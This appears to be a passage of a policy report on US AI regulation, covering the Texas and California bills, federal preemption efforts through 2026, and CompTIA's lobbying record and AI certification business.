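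*The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, from the advocacy group TCAI, says the bill shrank because of pushback from the tech lobby. It also notes that Capriglione had drafted the first version before the change of administration in Washington. Either the lobbying or the change of administration could explain the revision, and both probably contributed.

The Insights Association, a trade group for market researchers, supported HB 149 in comments to the Texas House of Representatives (2025) on behalf of more than 370 Texas members. A year earlier, it had opposed California's AB 2930.

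Abbott was less certain that the law would last. In his signing message, he noted that Congress was considering a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and said he was signing because it was unclear what the final federal law would be.

### California

California's AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is the best-documented of these bills. It would have required the developer of a résumé-screening program to assess it for bias before offering it to customers and every year afterward. If the assessment found a reasonable risk of algorithmic discrimination, the developer could not supply the program, and an employer such as a hospital chain could not use it, until the risk had been reduced. The ACLU found that Connecticut's bill lacked this obligation.

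The bill also addressed the staffing agencies' complaint. The hospital chain could skip its own assessment if the developer had done one and provided the required documents, and if the chain used the program as intended without substantially modifying it. This would have avoided much duplicated work. But a chain that hired an MSP to rework the program might have lost the exemption, which would have made customization riskier for the MSP's clients.

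Deployers with fewer than 55 employees were exempt unless their tools affected at least 1,000 people. The exemption did not extend to small developers.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) uses Amazon's hiring program to show why the bill was needed. Amazon built the program to pick the best few résumés out of a hundred. By 2015 the company had realized that the program was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way, because it had learned from ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. The California Chamber of Commerce replied to such cases that bias exists with or without software, and that better technology might one day reduce it. Both points are true, but Amazon found the problem by checking its program, and the bill would have required such checks.

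The industry split much as it had in Connecticut. A California Assembly analysis from April 2024 lists Microsoft and Workday as supporters, BSA as a supporter if the bill was amended, and TechNet, CCIA, CTIA and Chamber of Progress as opponents. Workday called a "wait and see" approach unworkable. TechNet said the bill duplicated rules that its licensed financial members already followed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed the bill, objecting to a single set of standards for such different kinds of decisions.

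Between them, the two committee analyses show which requests got into the bill.

| Request | Who made it | The bill by July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Define algorithmic discrimination by "unlawful" rather than "unjustified" treatment | Google and other businesses | Changed |
| Keep impact assessments out of public records | Business coalition | Changed for those given to the privacy agency |
| Cover tools that are a "substantial" factor in a decision, not only a "controlling" one | Labor and privacy groups | Changed |
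| Make the attorney general the only enforcer | Business coalition | Rejected |
| Remove or loosen the right to opt out | Business coalition | Kept for fully automated decisions, where technically feasible |

The change from "controlling" to "substantial" matters most for how such a law would work. Labor and privacy groups feared that a company could escape the bill by having an employee approve whatever the program recommended without reviewing it. In Connecticut, cable and telecommunications companies were still asking in 2026 for rules that would apply only where no person oversees the decision. A recruiter's review is a safeguard only if the recruiter reads the rejected résumés, and it is hard for a legislature to write a definition that excludes recruiters who just click "approve."

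Bauer-Kahan had already made substantial concessions. Her similar 2023 bill, AB 331, let individuals sue, while AB 2930 left enforcement to public bodies. They could seek $25,000 for each violation involving discrimination, but before suing they had to give the company 45 days to fix the problem. The Assembly passed AB 2930 by 50 votes to 14, but it never became law.

California's privacy agency was also writing rules on much the same subject. Its draft would have required businesses that used automated technology for significant decisions to assess the risks, notify people before using it and give them a chance to opt out. The Assembly's analysts suggested that Bauer-Kahan align the bill and the rules. Otherwise, a company could have faced two sets of rules in California, and a federal law aimed only at differences between states would not necessarily solve that problem.

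In a January 13, 2025 letter published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), business associations asked the agency to withdraw the rules. They said the rules exceeded its mandate and would burden businesses without advancing privacy. The agency completed a narrower version later that year.

California separately debated bills on the most powerful AI models. SB 1047 would have required developers and the companies that supply their computing power to adopt safeguards against critical harms, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

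SB 53 also shows why a missing name shouldn't be given too much weight. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to the bill. By the time of a later Assembly analysis, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended.

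## Federal AI rules, preemption and workforce training

CompTIA took only a few positions on AI in Washington. It backed a bill to expand the use of AI in federal agencies and asked Congress for voluntary guidance on AI's risks. No known statement by CompTIA, before or after the sale of its name, supports or opposes preemption of state AI laws. Its most persistent federal request was for workforce training, a field in which it also sold exams.

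### From the AI in Government Act to NIST

In September 2018, Senators Brian Schatz, Cory Gardner, Rob Portman and Kamala Harris introduced the AI in Government Act. CompTIA (2018) endorsed it on September 27. Elizabeth Hyman, who led CompTIA's public advocacy, praised the bill for encouraging agencies to use AI more widely, calling for an AI investment strategy and bringing industry and government together. The bill concerned the government's own use of AI, so it would have imposed no new duties on CompTIA's members and might have brought some of them business.

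In June 2019, CompTIA held a panel discussion with the House of Representatives' AI Caucus, with speakers from Intel, Dell and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. CompTIA (2019) advertised it as a chance to highlight the benefits of widespread AI adoption. Members also discussed AI, privacy and cybersecurity apprenticeships at one of CompTIA's "fly-ins", in which they traveled to Washington to lobby. According to CompTIA, they attended more than 170 meetings with members of Congress over two days. Their specific requests on AI are unknown.

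CompTIA made its clearest request on June 1, 2020, in a letter it signed with BSA, the Consumer Technology Association, the Information Technology Industry Council and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's technology center. The five groups asked a House spending subcommittee to direct NIST, the federal standards institute, to start work on a framework for managing AI risk. They wanted the instruction in "report language", the guidance a committee attaches to a spending bill.

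In the letter, posted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), the groups acknowledged that AI systems could produce biased outcomes in credit, housing and employment decisions, which Colorado set out to regulate four years later. But they argued that the risks vary too much between applications for a single technical or policy solution. They preferred that firms manage risk throughout a system's life, using a voluntary framework that NIST would develop with industry. They also hoped the framework would influence trading partners that were considering their own AI policies.

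Congress ordered the framework through the annual defense bill instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter Advocating for Federal Investment in AI R&D* (September 2020) asked for that. CompTIA had stopped lobbying a month earlier and did not sign. CTA was still lobbying and did not sign either, so CompTIA's missing signature alone would not prove much.

In a June 2022 letter to Congress on the defense bill, CompTIA drew attention to HR 7811, the Artificial Intelligence for National Security Act. This is its last known request to Congress on AI. CompTIA is not known to have commented on AI to any federal agency, while CTA commented on more than one draft of NIST's framework.

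### What the framework does

NIST published the framework in January 2023. It sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital chain that followed it would make someone responsible for its résumé-screening program (govern) and work out which applicants the program could harm (map). It would then compare how often the program rejects men and women with similar qualifications (measure) and fix or drop the program if it found a gap it couldn't justify (manage).

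The framework does not require the chain to do any of this. No regulator checks whether it does, and a rejected applicant has no right to see the results.

Industry likes the framework partly because it is flexible. CTA (2023) told two senators that it suits organizations of all sizes because it isn't tied to one sector or one use of AI. An MSP with ten employees can apply it in less detail than a bank would. A firm also risks no fine for applying it badly. Under a binding law, a firm with harmless software might still pay a lawyer to show that it had complied.

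The same flexibility lets a firm skip measurement, the step most likely to reveal bias. Voluntary guidance therefore works best for firms that already want to find their mistakes.

Voluntary guidance sometimes becomes a basis for law. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, drew on NIST's framework. A trade group that helps write such guidance may therefore be helping to write the standard for a later law.

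### CompTIA and preemption

The first major vote on preempting state AI laws came in 2025, almost five years after CompTIA closed its lobbying operation. That timing may fully explain CompTIA's silence on the issue. It is unclear whether GTIA, the renamed association, has taken a position since the separation.

CompTIA wanted a single federal privacy law. In an undated statement, it called for "a thoughtful approach to federal data privacy and security regulation" but did not mention preemption. A federal law ends a patchwork of state laws only if it displaces them, so CompTIA probably wanted preemption on privacy. But Congress can also set a minimum standard and let states go further, and CompTIA might have accepted that in a bill it otherwise liked. Inferring its position on AI preemption would require assuming both that it wanted preemption on privacy and that it held the same view on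 AI.

The other groups that signed the 2020 letter also offer little help, because they have since asked for different things. In May 2025, CTA (2025) "enthusiastically" supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) praised President Trump's executive order. BSA (2026) proposed more narrowly that a federal law on a specific AI issue should displace only state laws on that issue. Under BSA's rule, a federal law on the safety of the largest models would leave Connecticut's hiring rules in place.

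The Technology Councils of North America (TECNA), a separate federation of about 60 regional technology trade organizations, supported the ten-year moratorium. It cited the burden of conflicting state laws on startups and small businesses, and urged Congress to use the time to pass a preemptive federal law. TECNA's statement isn't evidence of CompTIA's position, although the two groups had previously worked together. CompTIA held its sixth annual fly-in, which covered apprenticeships and cybersecurity, in partnership with TECNA, and more than 140 executives and businesses from 29 states took part.

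### The federal contest, 2025 to 2026

Republicans put the ten-year moratorium in their 2025 budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected, and that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise sought support for adding a ban to the annual defense bill. Schatz, a sponsor of the AI bill that CompTIA had endorsed in 2018, called the idea "a poison pill." Congress enacted neither the moratorium nor the later ban.

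Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, in which he directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one depends on lawsuits and financial pressure. In a legislative framework released on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."

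The administration promised not to target state laws that protect consumers and children or prevent fraud, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). That exception is hard to interpret because Colorado's 2024 law was titled "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence." In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly displace a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

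The courts have not settled the question. ABC News reported in June that the White House had not indicated it would sue any state over its AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), however, mentions a Justice Department suit over Colorado's law. The two reports are hard to reconcile. Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled.

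Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft bill on June 4, 2026. It proposed preempting state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

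Obernolte and Trahan's current bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. In a November 19 summary, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast points out that it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

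As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces state AI laws. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. A broad moratorium on state AI laws therefore looks less likely than in 2025.

The FRONTIER Act would do little about the patchwork of state AI laws that most worried small technology firms. A managed service provider with hospital clients in several states would still have to learn each state's rules on hiring software. The act would mainly benefit companies that build advanced models, and even they would gain less from federal minimum standards than from a moratorium on state AI laws.

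### What CompTIA asked for on training

CompTIA's requests on workforce policy were more consistent. It wanted the government to support apprenticeships, employers to hire for skills rather than degrees, and Congress to pay for retraining.

Both training bills in CompTIA's federal lobbying disclosures concerned apprenticeships. At a fly-in on the technology workforce, CompTIA and its partners argued that a four-year degree is not the only way into a well-paid technology career. They also wanted employers and colleges to agree on skills frameworks (lists of what a worker in a given job should know) and use them to define credentials "at scale." They asked Congress to prioritize investment in retraining.

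During the first Trump administration, Thibodeaux signed the White House's Pledge to America's Workers and committed CompTIA to certifying 625,000 people. CompTIA quoted him as saying that hundreds of thousands of technology jobs were unfilled and that the industry had room for people without advanced degrees. CompTIA charged for its exams, so the commitment could also serve as a sales target.

None of these requests was specifically about AI training. When the second Trump administration sought pledges on AI education, CTA, ITI and the rival certification body ISACA all signed. CompTIA was not among the signatories listed in the White House's *Pledge to America's Youth* (2025) as of September 8, 2025, though it may have signed later.

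Congress has also considered bills on AI training. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, announced a bill that would give employers a tax credit for training their workers in AI. The credit would cover 30% of eligible costs, up to $2,500 per worker a year, according to ModernAction's *AI Workforce Training Act*. ISACA and ITI endorsed a 2025 Senate bill from Gary Peters and Eric Schmitt on a workforce framework for AI, according to statements collected by Capitol Releases. CompTIA is not known to have endorsed either bill.

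### The AI courses and exams

The company that now owns the CompTIA name sells short AI courses for people in any job and professional AI exams for technology workers.

| Product | Launch | Content | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Essentials | Before April 2026; exact date unconfirmed | Generative AI, chatbots, prompting, responsible use of data | Competency certificate |
| AI Prompting Essentials | Before April 2026; exact date unconfirmed | Prompt writing, automation, responsible use | Competency certificate |
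| SecAI+ | February 17, 2026 | Securing AI systems, using AI in security work, governance and compliance | Professional certification |
| Security+ V8 | Announced November 17, 2026 | The existing security exam, updated for AI | Professional certification |

SecAI+ is CompTIA's main AI credential. Candidates have 60 minutes to answer up to 60 questions and need to score 600 on a scale of 100 to 900, according to *CompTIA SecAI+ (SECAI)*, a page by the training vendor Fast Lane. Fast Lane recommends three to four years in IT and at least two in hands-on cybersecurity, so this is not an entry-level exam. ISACA and GIAC offer competing AI security certifications, as Korinchak (2026) noted in *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role*.

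The current prices of the SecAI+ exam and the two short courses are unconfirmed. The college CCBC lists an online preparation course, *AI Cybersecurity Analyst (SecAI+ Certification) (PCO 515)*, at $995, but that price is for the teaching, not the exam.

In spring 2026, CompTIA and the National Applied AI Consortium offered both short courses free to 100 high school teachers, according to CompTIA's *Free AI training and credentials available to high school teachers*. The teachers had to pass an assessment after each course to earn the certificate. The offer is generous, but it also introduces CompTIA's training to schools that might later buy it.

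### Who gains from public money for training

CompTIA can earn revenue from public training money even if no law names it. If an employer paid $995 for a worker's SecAI+ course and the course qualified for the proposed tax credit, the government would cover about $299. An employer would reach the credit's $2,500 limit after spending about $8,333 on a worker, which is enough for several courses and exams.

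The nonprofit association had a similar interest before the sale, because exam and training revenue supported its budget. But it could spend the surplus on members, while the private equity firms that bought the business expect a return. When the company appointed Sean Ryan as chief executive in July 2026, it said the appointment signaled an "accelerated push toward growth" (CompTIA, 2026).

Skills frameworks raise a related conflict of interest. In October, CompTIA (2026) announced an effort to define the skills workers need to manage AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. CompTIA is a reasonable choice for this work because it has decades of experience writing exams. But if employers or agencies adopt its definitions, it will be well placed to sell the matching exam. A government that pays for training could reduce the conflict by accepting any exam that meets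 a public standard.

The company's interest in AI regulation itself is less clear. SecAI+ covers governance and compliance, and new state laws could increase demand for people who understand them. A single federal standard would be easier to teach, but the company might sell more training if state laws differ. This is another reason not to assume that it shares the views of the trade groups that want preemption.

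### Do the certifications help workers?

The best argument for certifications is that they let people without a degree prove what they know. An employer that can't judge an applicant's skills from a résumé can at least see that she passed a standard exam. An exam also takes less time than a degree, and CompTIA's exams are not tied to one manufacturer's products.

In *President Trump's AI Action Plan Positions US as the Global Leader*, ASAE, which represents associations, calls them the country's primary source of education and training after college and says it wants them to help create the government's AI training programs. That argument supported CompTIA better when an association still owned its exams.

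CompTIA's figures don't show how much a certificate is worth. With its 2020-era pledge, CompTIA reported that the median technology job paid $82,000, nearly double the national median. But that figure covers all technology workers, including software engineers with degrees. People who pass an exam may also have been more motivated or experienced to begin with. To find a certificate's effect, a researcher would need to compare similar people with and without one.

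A randomized trial of a program called WorkAdvance comes closer. The research organization MDRC found that people offered training by Per Scholas, a New York nonprofit that prepared students for CompTIA's A+ exam, later earned substantially more than a control group. The program also provided career coaching and help finding work, so the gains can't be attributed to the certificate alone. The training covered entry-level IT, not AI. SecAI+ has existed for less than ten months, which is too short to measure a lasting effect on pay.
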